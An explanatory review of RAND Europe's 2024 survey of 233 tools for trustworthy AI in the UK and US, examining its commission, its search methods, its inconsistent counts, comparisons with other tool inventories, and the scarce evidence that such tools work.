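# RAND Europe's 2024 report on tools for trustworthy AI in the UK and the US

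## What the study was asked to do

*Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* surveys the methods that organisations in the United Kingdom and the United States have developed for checking AI systems and making them safer, fairer and more reliable. RAND Europe, a not-for-profit research organisation that works on public policy, published it in May 2024. Salil Gunashekar and Henri van Soest wrote it with Michelle Qu, Chryssa Politi, Maria Chiara Aquilino and Gregory Smith. They listed 233 tools, about 70% of them American. The American tools were more often software, and the British ones were more often procedures such as audits. The authors found little evidence that anyone had formally assessed whether the tools work.

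### The commission

The British Embassy in Washington commissioned the study through two ministries in London, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The study took about eight weeks, from November 2023 to January 2024. The authors stopped collecting tools in mid-January, though the published report includes some policy news up to April.

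The embassy wanted material for diplomacy. According to RAND's project page for *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, the task was to examine the range of tools in the UK and the US, identify what helped or hindered alignment between the two countries, and offer considerations for policymakers. Gunashekar and colleagues hoped to inform future cooperation between the two governments and wrote mainly for officials. This helps explain why the report is a catalogue of tools with six proposals, and why a company looking for a good bias test will find tests listed but not ranked.

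DSIT helped commission the study, ran one of the online collections from which the authors drew their list, and is named in all six proposals as a body to involve. This is fairly ordinary for a short policy study, and the authors state that the views are their own and not government policy. Still, the proposals are best read as advice to a client about work it had already begun, rather than as an independent assessment of British policy.

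### Policy in late 2023

The study began during a busy period for AI policy. In March 2023 the British government presented its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators and gave them five shared principles to apply in their own sectors. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Joe Biden issued the Atlantic Declaration, a statement on economic partnership that the RAND authors later used as one frame for their proposals. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Days later Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where attending countries signed a declaration recommending, among other things, that firms test and evaluate their most advanced models.

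Both governments also announced AI safety institutes that November. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) records that on 1 April 2024 they agreed a memorandum setting up a partnership between the two institutes. So the cooperation that the embassy wanted to inform was already developing while RAND Europe was preparing its report.

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Atlantic Declaration and the Bletchley Declaration were political statements without legal force, and both leaders behind the Atlantic Declaration have left office. It is hard to say how much either declaration still guides officials.

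The white paper has outlasted the government that published it, mostly because nothing has replaced it. According to *UK AI regulation*, a guide by the law firm RPC, a promised AI bill was due in late 2024 but never appeared, even in draft, so the white paper and the government's 2024 response to it remain the available guidance. In January 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the Labour government, described much the same approach to the House of Lords, with existing regulators applying principles such as safety, fairness and transparency (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights disagrees, and in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) its chair, Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that common international principles should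 come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government had set no timetable for a bill.

DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* announced that other departments would take over its functions, with AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) moving to the Cabinet Office. Another department must therefore take responsibility for any proposal that the report addresses to DSIT.

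### From principles to tools

The report starts from the complaint that the many AI principles governments and international bodies had written by 2023 named goals without explaining how to reach them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) makes a similar distinction, describing the white paper's principles as the "what" and tools as the "how".

Under the British fairness principle, for example, an AI system should not discriminate unfairly. Engineers at a company that uses a model to shortlist job applicants can agree with this and still not know what to compute to put it into practice.

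AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit from IBM's research division, contains metrics for measuring bias, instructions for using them, and algorithms for reducing bias in datasets and models. The simplest kind of metric compares selection rates between groups. If a model shortlists 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the gap is 20 percentage points, and a woman's chance is 0.6 times a man's. Another kind compares selection rates among qualified applicants only. If 30 of the women and 50 of the men were qualified, and the model picked exactly those people, the gap would be zero on the second metric but still 20 points on the first.

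Both numbers are correct, and software can produce either. People who know the law and the setting have to decide which one matters for this job and how big a gap the company may tolerate. The UK government's guidance on bias audits separates these questions. An auditor has to settle what "bias" and "fairness" mean in the case at hand, what processes the organisation has for responsible development, which metrics to use, and what result would be good enough to let the system go live. Software helps mainly with the metrics. For the rest, the guidance points to published standards, including some on terminology and some on management. This is a decent reason to count standards and audit processes as tools alongside software, as the RAND report does.

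### The three terms

*Trustworthy AI* has no universally accepted definition, as Gunashekar and colleagues acknowledge. They call an AI system trustworthy, in general, when people can reliably develop and deploy it without adverse consequences for individuals, groups or society. Hardly any system meets this definition if it is taken literally, since even a very good medical classifier will misclassify some patients. The definition also depends on consequences, many of which appear only after deployment. It works better as a statement of the aim. To decide what belonged in the study, the authors relied on lists of characteristics such as fairness, transparency and safety.

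Trustworthiness is also different from trust. *Circle of trust*, which summarises the study on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that people may trust a system that does not deserve it if its faults are hard for them to see. Improving a system also does not guarantee that anyone will trust it more. The study is about the quality of the systems and did not measure public confidence.

A *tool for trustworthy AI* is a method, technique, mechanism or practice that helps measure, evaluate, communicate or improve the trustworthiness of an AI system. Checklists and training courses qualify, as well as software.

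The UK government uses the term *AI assurance*, which comes originally from accountancy, to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against an agreed benchmark. Communicating means passing the findings to those who need them, perhaps in a report or, eventually, a certificate.

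The two ideas overlap heavily, and British officials have used "tools for trustworthy AI" as a common name for assurance techniques and technical standards. RAND's definition also includes improving trustworthiness. The metrics in AI Fairness 360, for example, are assurance in the strict sense because they describe a model. The toolkit also has algorithms that reduce bias by changing the data or the model. These count as tools under RAND's definition, but they are not obviously a form of measuring, evaluating or communicating.

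### Four lists of principles

Gunashekar and colleagues combined four existing frameworks to decide which qualities a tool might serve. They took five principles from the British white paper and seven characteristics from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023. The other two frameworks date from 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles.

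The table below sorts the entries by theme. Where a framework covers a theme only within another entry, the cell names that entry. A dash means the theme has no clear place in the list.

| Theme | UK white paper | NIST | European Commission | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and robustness | Safety, security and robustness | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety |
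| Transparency | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Accountability | Accountability and governance | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability |
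| Privacy | – | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Under human-centred values |
| Human control | – | – | Human agency and oversight | Under human-centred values |
| Challenging a decision | Contestability and redress | – | Under the ethical principle of fairness | Under transparency |
| Society and environment | – | Partly under "safe" | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

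All four lists cover the first four themes, though the same word can mean different things in different lists, as "fairness" does. A longer list doesn't necessarily cover more. NIST's has seven entries partly because it uses three for what the British white paper puts under one heading, and the OECD's five entries cover a wider range than NIST's seven.

The frameworks differ in the lower half of the table. The British list has no entry for privacy, but data protection law applies to AI systems anyway. Only the British list makes the right to contest a decision a separate principle. The European and OECD lists also cover a system's effects on society and the environment, and the European list makes human oversight a separate requirement.

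They also differ in structure. NIST describes properties of a system and expects developers to balance them according to the context of use. The Commission's experts arranged theirs in layers. AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Four ethical principles, including respect for human autonomy and prevention of harm, must always hold, and the seven requirements serve those principles. NIST anticipates that a developer may give up some explainability to gain accuracy. Under the European guidelines, the same developer has to show that the result still respects the principle of "explicability", under which decisions should be explainable as far as possible.

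Gunashekar and colleagues deliberately included tools that served a quality on any of the four lists, without trying to settle the differences between the lists. Admitting only the qualities common to all four would have excluded a good deal. IBM's AI Privacy 360, a toolkit for assessing privacy risks, does not correspond to any British principle. SECure, a proposed social and environmental certificate for AI systems, rests largely on concerns that the European and OECD lists spell out and the British one omits.

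The broad reading of "tool" also let in some items that fit poorly with the report's own starting point. Its examples include Counterfit, a command-line program from Microsoft that attacks a customer's AI model to expose security weaknesses. They also include the Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society, another list of principles, such as beneficence, autonomy and justice, from an international group of researchers called AI4People. The authors concede that such high-level guidelines cannot be put directly into practice, but include them because people in the field regard them as tools. The list therefore contains a few items that do not close the gap between principle and practice.

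### What the authors left out

The researchers did not test AI Fairness 360 or any other tool on a real model. They say that they did not evaluate effectiveness and that their examples are not endorsements. A tool's inclusion in the list means that someone developed it and the researchers found a description of it. They had eight weeks, which would not have been enough time to do much more.

The researchers also limited the study to the UK and the US. They drew on European and OECD principles to help define trustworthiness, but a tool from France or Singapore, for example, fell outside the search unless it had some British or American connection. They accept that this excluded important developments elsewhere, but say they are confident that they gave a fair picture of both countries. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, published in December 2023 while the RAND study was under way,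 examined AI governance tools around the world and documented faults in some of them.

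## How the 233 tools were found and counted

Gunashekar and colleagues first consulted three experts at the RAND Corporation, RAND Europe's American parent, by email or video call. The experts gave them an initial overview of the field and suggested documents to read and people to interview. This saved time in an eight-week study that ran over the Christmas holidays, but it also meant that the later steps relied on people and sources RAND staff already knew.

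### The search

The researchers then looked for tools in the OECD Catalogue, the DSIT Portfolio, technology companies' toolkits, and Google. They do not list their Google search terms, so nobody could repeat the search exactly. They also do not state how many of the 233 tools came from each source, so readers have to guess each source's influence from its contents.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is an open online collection. Developers and third parties submit tools from around the world, and OECD staff check the submissions for accuracy. The catalogue gave the researchers a large stock of tools in one place, and they also adopted its division into technical, procedural and educational tools, which comes from work by an OECD expert group.

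The OECD catalogue misses tools that nobody submits, except for some software that is added automatically. A program retrieves popular AI projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and enters them as technical tools. The OECD defines "popular" as roughly the top 1% of projects in one passage and the top 10% in another. ChatGPT fills in fields such as the intended users, and the entries are then reviewed. The OECD does not say when this automatic intake began, so it is unclear whether it affected RAND's list, which closed in January 2024. If it did, open-source code had an easier route into the list than, for example, an audit method that a consultancy describes only on its own website.

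The catalogue also includes some items that do not obviously make AI more trustworthy. In 2026, for example, the OECD listed FlowMS, which uses AI to spot abnormal water use in Amazon's buildings.

The DSIT Portfolio, by contrast, publishes case studies in which organisations describe how they checked an AI system. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then part of DSIT, built the first round with techUK, a trade association, and opened it to submissions from all sectors, as CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) explains. The portfolio launched in June 2023 with fourteen case studies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*.

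DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* gave the researchers British examples that a search for software would have missed. It names mostly procedures (impact assessments, bias and compliance audits, certification and conformity assessment), along with performance testing and mathematical verification. The researchers mention no comparable American collection among their sources.

A case study is also different from a tool. On 12 December 2023, during the study, the AI testing company Advai announced that eight of its use cases had been selected for the Portfolio (Carruthers 2023, *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal*). If RAND's researchers entered all eight separately, one company would account for 12% of the British list. DSIT also planned for the OECD Catalogue to include the Portfolio's case studies, so a search of both could find the same item twice. Gunashekar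 and colleagues say they cleaned and harmonised the data but don't explain how they handled duplicates.

The researchers give Microsoft, IBM and Google as examples of companies whose toolkits they searched for by name. Including these toolkits was reasonable because they are well known and easy to obtain. But all three companies are American and their toolkits are software, so the search was bound to add technical tools to the American side.

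### Questions to experts

Alongside the search, the team invited 64 experts in the US, the UK and the EU to add tools to an online form, which could bring in tools that no database listed. The form stayed open throughout the study and also asked for useful reports and views on US-UK cooperation. Ten people responded, or about 16%. The other 54 may have had nothing to add, or no time in December, so the low response is weak evidence that the databases listed most existing tools.

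The team also interviewed ten people from universities, industry, government and non-profit organisations in the UK and the US, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Some had a connection to a tool on the list. The researchers adapted the questions to each person and asked about particular tools, wider trends, difficulties in using tools, and gaps in UK–US cooperation. Interviewees can explain things that a catalogue entry leaves out, such as why a company built a tool. However, ten interviews across two countries and four sectors average just over one per combination of country and sector, and the researchers did not independently check everything the interviewees told them.

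Some of the report's explanations therefore rely on very few interviewees. For example, Gunashekar and colleagues suggest that procedural tools are rarer in the US because of cultural differences and weaker support for certification there. They cite one interviewee for this and acknowledge that they could not verify it without examining the tools more closely.

### The spreadsheet

For each tool, the researchers recorded its name, developer, country, development period, type, aim, development stage and intended audience, along with a short description. The published longlist adds details such as the target sector and the people the tool affects. None of these fields covers whether anyone had tested the tool.

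The team copied most of this information from the sources and used its own judgement where they were unclear. Some entries are fuller than others, and the authors warn that some may be out of date. Core team members then discussed the tools, looking for common themes and differences, and added material from the interviews.

Discussion can catch an odd label, but the report does not mention having two people classify the same tools separately, which would have shown how often they disagreed. Disagreement seems likely because the line between technical and procedural tools is blurred. The report defines technical tools as code or algorithms that developers can run on a model or dataset. Its description of procedural tools includes red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Counterfit, Microsoft's program for red-teaming AI models, fits both descriptions,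 and the report classifies it as technical.

This is defensible because Counterfit is code, while a company's plan for using it would be a procedure. *Circle of trust* draws a clearer distinction between technical tools, which concern the model itself, and procedural tools, which offer guidance on how to implement AI. In the OECD's own categories, however, standards and lifecycle tools appear under both headings. The researchers could give a tool more than one label, which avoids some hard choices but makes the totals depend on how freely they added second labels.

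The researchers mostly followed their sources in deciding what counted as one tool, so the 233 include both individual tools and toolkits that may contain other tools. A source can list the same tool twice. In 2026, for example, the OECD listed the Australian government's GovAI platform once as a technical tool and once as an educational one. A source can also group many tools under one entry, as the OECD does with the *Mozilla Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Project*, a project to survey a whole field of audit tools.

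### The counts

The researchers associated 163 of the 233 tools with the US and 66 with the UK. The other four were collaborations between organisations in the two countries. The researchers treat the total as a sign of a "potentially fragmented landscape". They may be right, but the total does not distinguish tools that do different jobs from tools that duplicate one another, such as several versions of the same bias test, and duplication would be the less healthy situation.

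The table gives the main counts. Its percentages are shares of each country's tools, recalculated from the printed counts.

| | US (163 tools) | UK (66 tools) | Total as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 119 (73%) | 37 (56%) | 155 |
| Procedural | 49 (30%) | 38 (58%) | 87 |
| Educational | 16 (10%) | 8 (12%) | 19 |
| Toolkits or software | 115 (71%) | 23 (35%) | 138 |
| Audit processes | 5 (3%) | 13 (20%) | 18 |
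| Involving academia | 45 (28%) | 6 (9%) | – |

The first three totals add up to 261. This is fine, because a tool can have several labels. Other figures do not fit together:

- The American and British technical tools add up to 156, one more than the printed total. Counting one joint tool under both countries would explain this, though the 163 and 66 are supposed to exclude joint tools.
- The educational tools add up to 24, against a printed total of 19. Even if all four joint tools were educational and the researchers counted each of them twice, the total would be 20. At least one of the three printed numbers must be wrong.
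- Five and 13 audit processes out of 18 are 28% and 72%. The report prints 32% and 68%, which would be right for six and 13 out of 19, so these may be left over from an earlier count.

A few other percentages are a point too low, such as 72% for the American technical share. None of these errors reverses a finding. But they suggest that nobody checked the final numbers carefully against the spreadsheet, so small differences in the report deserve little weight.

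The researchers also sorted the tools by the quality they were meant to promote. They linked 93 tools (40%) to fairness, 74 (32%) to accountability and only 16 (7%) to sustainability. A tool could again appear under several headings. Some headings overlap, with "transparency" listed both alone and together with explainability. Another, "performance", is broad enough to include much ordinary machine learning. One of the report's examples of American collaboration is AdaNet, a method from Google and New York University for learning the structure of a neural network.

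The researchers classified the tools by maturity using the OECD's four stages: under development, presented in a published document, available as a product, and implemented in multiple projects. They put 75 tools in the first stage and 111, nearly half the list, in the last. The other 47 were in between or had no recorded stage. Many of the reports of use in multiple projects came from the tools' own developers.

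The academic figures have a similar weakness. The researchers found universities involved in 45 American tools and six British ones, and only one British university working with outside partners. It is unclear from the wording whether that one is among the six. Some of the American examples are research papers, including one by Microsoft Research and the University of Pennsylvania on auditing models for unfairness to subgroups. British universities publish such methods too, but a search that relied on a Portfolio set up with a trade association could easily have missed them.

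### The contrast between the two countries

Gunashekar and colleagues state the study's best-known finding on RAND's project page: the American landscape is more technical and the British one more procedural. The counts support this comparison, but the British part of the list has almost as many technical tools (37) as procedural ones (38). British tools were also more likely to have several labels, with an average of 1.26 per tool against 1.13 for American tools.

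Most of the American lead comes from software. Without the 138 toolkits and software packages, the list has 48 American tools and 43 British ones. So the US share of about 70% depends heavily on how thoroughly the researchers searched for software in each country and whether they counted a toolkit once or several times.

The gaps between the British and American tools, 17 percentage points in the technical share and 28 in the procedural share, would be hard to put down to chance if the two parts of the list were random samples. They are not, so the usual statistical tests do not help much. A hypothetical calculation, which is not in RAND Europe's report, gives some idea of how far the sources could have distorted the contrast. If the search picked up too many purely technical American tools, bringing the American technical share down to the British 56% would mean removing 63 of them, more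 than half of all the American technical tools. That would leave 56 technical tools out of 100. Double-counting a few toolkits and their parts would account for far fewer than 63. Even after the removal, 49% of the American tools would be procedural, still below the British 58%.

The British share of technical tools is easier to shift. The UK list has 29 tools with no technical label, and removing 16 of them would leave 37 technical tools out of 50, or 74%, about the same as the American share. The Portfolio could have supplied that many, since it opened with fourteen case studies and grew over the following months, although some of its case studies are technical. The count of audit processes is especially sensitive to the choice of sources. The UK has 13 and the US has five, despite the UK's much shorter list, but one of the main British sources was set up to collect audits and similar checks.

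The contrast is still a reasonable guess, even though the search was uneven. The largest technology companies are American and publish a lot of software, while the British government has spent years promoting assurance as an industry. A fairer test would compare the two countries within a single source, such as the OECD Catalogue, after removing case studies that came from the Portfolio.

Gunashekar and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the work a rapid analysis, describe the tools as illustrative examples, and say that the list is neither exhaustive nor definitive and that they interviewed few people. In defence of their approach, they say that they drew on comprehensive, current databases, added searches and expert suggestions, and used the interviews only as a supplement.

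This answer works well for a list of examples but less well for the percentages. A database can be comprehensive in the sense of being large and still contain far more of one kind of tool than another, and illustrative examples cannot show what share of a country's tools is technical. The report nevertheless puts the national percentages in its opening summary and the caveats in the annex.

### Other ways of counting

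Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) spent much longer on a narrower subject, tools for auditing AI, in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They started with 148 tools in August 2022, added 181 by October and another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390. In areas where they had few examples, they searched Google and GitHub for more until they stopped finding new kinds of tool. One author labelled each tool and at least one other reviewed the labels. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who build tools or carry out audits.

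Their list is also biased. Nearly all the tools come from Western organisations, because they searched mainly in English and trial searches in other languages found nothing new. The largest group, with 184 tools, consists of standards, checklists, statements of principle and similar aids, and only 8% of these include any code or data. Tools for analysing a model's performance come second, with 116. By contrast, about two-thirds of RAND's list is technical. The two studies used different categories, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to think that the technical share of such a list depends a good deal on where its compilers look.

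Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, were stricter. They ran many combinations of search terms through two academic search engines, kept the top 100 results from each, and found 1,313 different papers. Dropping papers on unrelated uses of AI, such as financial auditing, left 416. They then applied written rules that reduced the collection to 226 tools. To be included, a tool needed a concrete method and a recognisable user or stage of development. The rules excluded very narrow techniques, such as a single method for explaining a model's outputs, and high-level guidance, which would have ruled out the AI4People principles on RAND's list.

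Two authors separately labelled a small subset and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was high, at 0.88 for the stage of development and 0.82 for the user's role. This approach favours tools with an academic paper behind them. RAND's looser search was better at finding company software and consultancy services, which often have no such paper. Still, even in eight weeks, RAND could have used written rules and had two people label a subset, which would have made the contrast between the countries easier to trust.

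Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) brought together a much larger collection of more than 1,200 resources in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, published in April 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They stopped collecting in late 2025, almost two years after RAND Europe. They condensed recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 232 steps that an organisation should take, and attached useful papers, reports and other documents to each step. Someone who needs to test a model for bias can look up that step and find things to read. Most of the 1,200 resources are documents about how to do something, so the increase from 233 does not mean that the number of tools has grown fivefold.

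## How the tools are made and whether they work

Gunashekar and colleagues also drew conclusions about who makes these tools, how they work and whether anyone checks them, but the evidence for these is mostly thinner than for their counts. Descriptions of particular tools come from the developers' own publications, and much of the rest comes from interviews. The footnotes identify the ten anonymous interviewees by number, so readers can see how many people support each statement. Nearly all the report's information on how large companies' toolkits work comes from Interviewee 5, who may well be right but has little corroboration in the report. Interviewee 5 also supports parts of the findings on assessment and on foundation models.

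### From principles to practical tools

According to the interviewees, thinking about AI ethics first led to high-level guidelines. Governments then tried to turn the principles into law, as the European Commission did with its proposed AI regulation. The need to apply such laws led to discussion of standards. Five of the ten interviewees supported some part of this account, more than supported any other finding.

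The actual sequence was less strict. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBM's bias toolkit a year before the OECD and the Commission's experts issued their principles, and well before the Commission proposed a law. Gunashekar and colleagues say only that their examples "broadly reflect" the sequence. They had recorded when developers built each tool, so they could have checked the sequence against those dates.

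The AI4People framework has five principles. Beneficence covers well-being, dignity and the environment, and non-maleficence covers privacy and security. Autonomy means balancing the decisions people hand over to AI with those they keep. Justice means preserving prosperity and solidarity, and explicability means that people must be able to understand an AI system's decisions.

Counterfit automates known attacks that a security specialist can run against a particular model. Microsoft advertised that it could assess models hosted anywhere, accepted text, images or generic input, and did not require users to deal with a model's internal workings. But it tests only security, which is one part of one AI4People principle, so a hiring model that withstands every attack could still discriminate.

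Between the two, one interviewee placed compliance-based methods that help businesses without specialist staff evaluate the AI they use.

### How a company toolkit works

IBM, Microsoft and Google have each built public toolkits that collect many separate tools. Interviewee 5 described them as general "wrappers" from which users pick what they need, plug it into a model and get a kind of report card. The toolkits can also help find bugs in the input data or problems with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The companies also build special versions for some clients, for instance when a system has an unusual design or when the client needs a different emphasis in testing, as with military targeting.

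Gunashekar and colleagues list six IBM toolkits, which cover fairness, privacy, explainability, uncertainty, governance factsheets and defence against attacks. With the fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360, Bellamy and colleagues wanted to move fairness research into industrial use and give researchers a common framework for comparing algorithms. It has more than 71 bias metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng and colleagues, 2022). IBM donated it to a Linux Foundation body in 2020.

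A user first tells the toolkit which groups to compare and which outcome is favourable. The toolkit computes the chosen metrics and explains them. The user can then apply an algorithm that changes the training data, the training process or the model's outputs, and recompute the metrics.

Suppose the shortlisting figures used earlier, 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, come from a company's records of its managers' past decisions. American employment guidelines contain a "four-fifths rule", which Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum explained to Hendrix (2024) in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate here is 60% of the men's, so these records fail the test.

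Reweighing is one way to repair the data before training. If sex and outcome were unrelated, managers would have shortlisted 40 people from each group. The algorithm therefore gives each shortlisted woman a weight of 40/30, or 1.33, and each shortlisted man a weight of 40/50, or 0.8. Each rejected woman gets a weight of 60/70, and each rejected man 60/50. In the weighted data, both groups have a shortlisting rate of 40%, so the ratio between the rates is 1.

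A model trained on the weighted data should favour men less, but it may still favour them because other details in an application can reveal a person's sex. The user therefore has to measure the new model's decisions too. With more than 71 metrics available, a developer who wants a good result can probably find a metric that gives one.

### Rules at companies outside the AI industry

Gunashekar and colleagues also looked at large companies that use AI but aren't usually considered AI or technology companies. They base this finding on the companies' own documents and cite no interviewee for it. They give one example each from the UK and the US.

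The American telecommunications company Comcast has a set of security and privacy requirements called Project Guardrail. Every AI application that Comcast develops or deploys must meet a baseline set. Models that keep learning must also meet a second set, and models that interact with users must meet a third. A customer service chatbot that learned from its conversations would therefore have to meet all three. The extra requirements for learning models make sense because such a model can change after it has passed a check.

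Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, developed the Aletheia framework for its own use and later published it. It covers 32 facets of social impact, trust, transparency and governance, and guides developers, executives and boards in deciding how to deploy AI.

Company rules of this kind, unlike a bias metric, can reach the people who decide whether to deploy a system. Gunashekar and colleagues find these rules especially interesting for studying practical effects because they grew out of existing work processes. That seems right, but they give no figures on how often either set of rules changed or stopped a project, which would be the most useful thing to know.

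### Developers and independent assessors

Companies that build AI models have what interviewee 5 called a "head start" in testing them, because they know how the models work and can make testing part of product development. Outsiders with less access may miss faults that the developer could find quickly.

Developers also have a reason to choose tests their products will pass. Kaye told Hendrix that companies should take part in evaluation because they know how their systems work, but should not be "grading their own homework". She pointed to Chile, whose government changed its standard bidding terms for public AI projects so that agencies could tell vendors how to measure qualities such as fairness.

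Hiring an outside auditor does not fully solve this. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring algorithms and the incentives around them. It concluded that audits alone would not produce accountability, and called for specific standards and regulatory oversight. An auditor is not very independent if the developer pays them and chooses their questions. It is probably best for developers to test their own models thoroughly, and for outsiders who have good access and choose their own tests to check the results.

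### The missing evidence

Gunashekar and colleagues concluded that people rarely assess the tools formally for quality or effectiveness, that users seldom publish their experiences, and that nobody seems to have compared groups of similar tools systematically. They cite four interviewees in all for these conclusions, on which they based one of their recommendations. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because an eight-week study could easily miss existing evaluations, but other researchers have searched more thoroughly and found much the same.

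One of the few assessments the RAND team found came from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, which in 2020 examined tools for auditing AI in recruitment. Its *Artificial intelligence in hiring* concluded that the tools were often inadequate for ensuring compliance with British equality law, good governance and best practice.

DiversityQ's *Rush to adopt new tech could see companies breaking equality law* reports that the tools' makers routinely relied on American legal assumptions and were rarely clear about their purpose or methods. It also reports that the tools gave only a "snapshot" of bias, without evaluating a system's effects over time, and were poorly equipped to deal with many kinds of bias after detecting them.

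A hypothetical example shows how a one-time audit can mislead. A model shortlists 50% of applicants with an unbroken work record and 20% of those with a career break. At the time of the audit, 20 of 100 female applicants and 10 of 100 male applicants have had a break. The model shortlists 44 women and 47 men, a ratio of 0.94, and passes the four-fifths test. A year later, after many women have left work to care for relatives, 60 of 100 female applicants have had a break, while the number for men is the same. The unchanged model now shortlists 32 women and 47 men, a ratio of 0.68, which would fail the test, but the company still has its good audit result.

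IFOW proposed making technical auditing part of a wider equality impact assessment. According to SCL's *Institute of Work* (2020), the assessment would start before deployment, continue afterwards and focus on four human decisions: which system to use, which data to train it on, which outcome to predict and which variables to include. In the example, an assessor might have asked at the start why career breaks should count against applicants at all.

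The IFOW study reviewed the strengths and limits of the audit tools. It is good evidence that their designs did not suit British law, but a review cannot show whether employers who used the tools discriminated less than others. The OECD Catalogue counts this critique of audit tools as a tool itself, presumably because it ends with a proposed process, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* entry notes.

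The World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit organisation, reported in 2023 that seven of the 18 AI governance tools it reviewed (38.9%) contained problematic measures. Each of the seven mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that academic researchers have criticised. The 18 tools came from a wider set of over 30 items from governments and international bodies, and were the ones that fully met the organisation's definition of a governance tool.

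Some software applies the four-fifths rule outside the American employment cases for which regulators wrote it. Even in those cases, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said in 2023 that it was "worrisome" when employers or vendors suggested that meeting the rule's 80% benchmark was enough.

The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP divides the credit among the inputs using a game theory formula that Lloyd Shapley worked out at RAND in 1951. LIME fits a simpler model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Tim Miller, a professor of AI at the University of Queensland, told the World Privacy Forum that LIME was unstable and inappropriate for explaining machine learning, and that SHAP-based methods were also limited.

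The criterion was very broad, since mentioning a disputed method was enough. The US Government Accountability Office's framework counts as problematic because it gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. AI Fairness 360 is suspect because the documentation for one of its algorithms cites research based on the 80% benchmark. A Singaporean document counts even though a related one warned that SHAP and LIME might themselves introduce bias. The OECD Catalogue, which has 15 entries that feature the disputed methods, counts as a single tool. The Accountability Office's framework was the only one of the five British and American tools in the sample to be counted as problematic.

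The 38% figure shows that official bodies pass on disputed methods, often without a warning. It is not a failure rate, and a sample of 18 would be too small to give a reliable one. The finding also matters for RAND's list, because the OECD Catalogue was one of its main sources.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, give the best evidence on the gap. They began with 243 tools, excluded 98 that were unavailable or did not fit their definition, and chose 27 of the remaining 145 to cover a wide range of types and makers. They then read 37 publications about those 27 to see how people had evaluated the tools.

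Most evaluators had studied usability, meaning how easily people can use a tool. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool causes the result its makers want, such as a fairer system. Two of these studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

Evaluators usually ran small studies in which individuals tried a tool on a public dataset. Some recruited only computer science students or people at their own company. These studies can show that an engineer understands a bias toolkit and finds it easy to use, but not whether her manager would delay a product because of what she found.

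Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for all tools. They also saw only public documents from a search in late 2022. Companies may have better evaluations that they keep private, but those are not much help to anyone else choosing a tool.

They suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that reviews studies of what works. The equivalent for AI might be to give a toolkit to some development teams but not others and compare the systems they build. This would be hard because software changes during a trial, companies are reluctant to admit researchers, and people disagree about how to measure fairness. But education researchers still manage to run trials, even though schools also change during them.

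More recent work suggests that the gap remained. In April 2025 Responsible AI UK, which funds and coordinates academic research, held an online workshop with people from government, industry and toolkit projects. The resulting paper, *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), reports little evidence that organisations widely use the tools in the OECD Catalogue, and not enough evidence of the effectiveness, costs and benefits of toolkits in general. That July the Catalogue had 939 entries, after a review removed some, but no assessments of how well they worked. Participants also worried about companies completing a checklist without changing anything. These are mostly the views of people in the field, but several of them make toolkits and so have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

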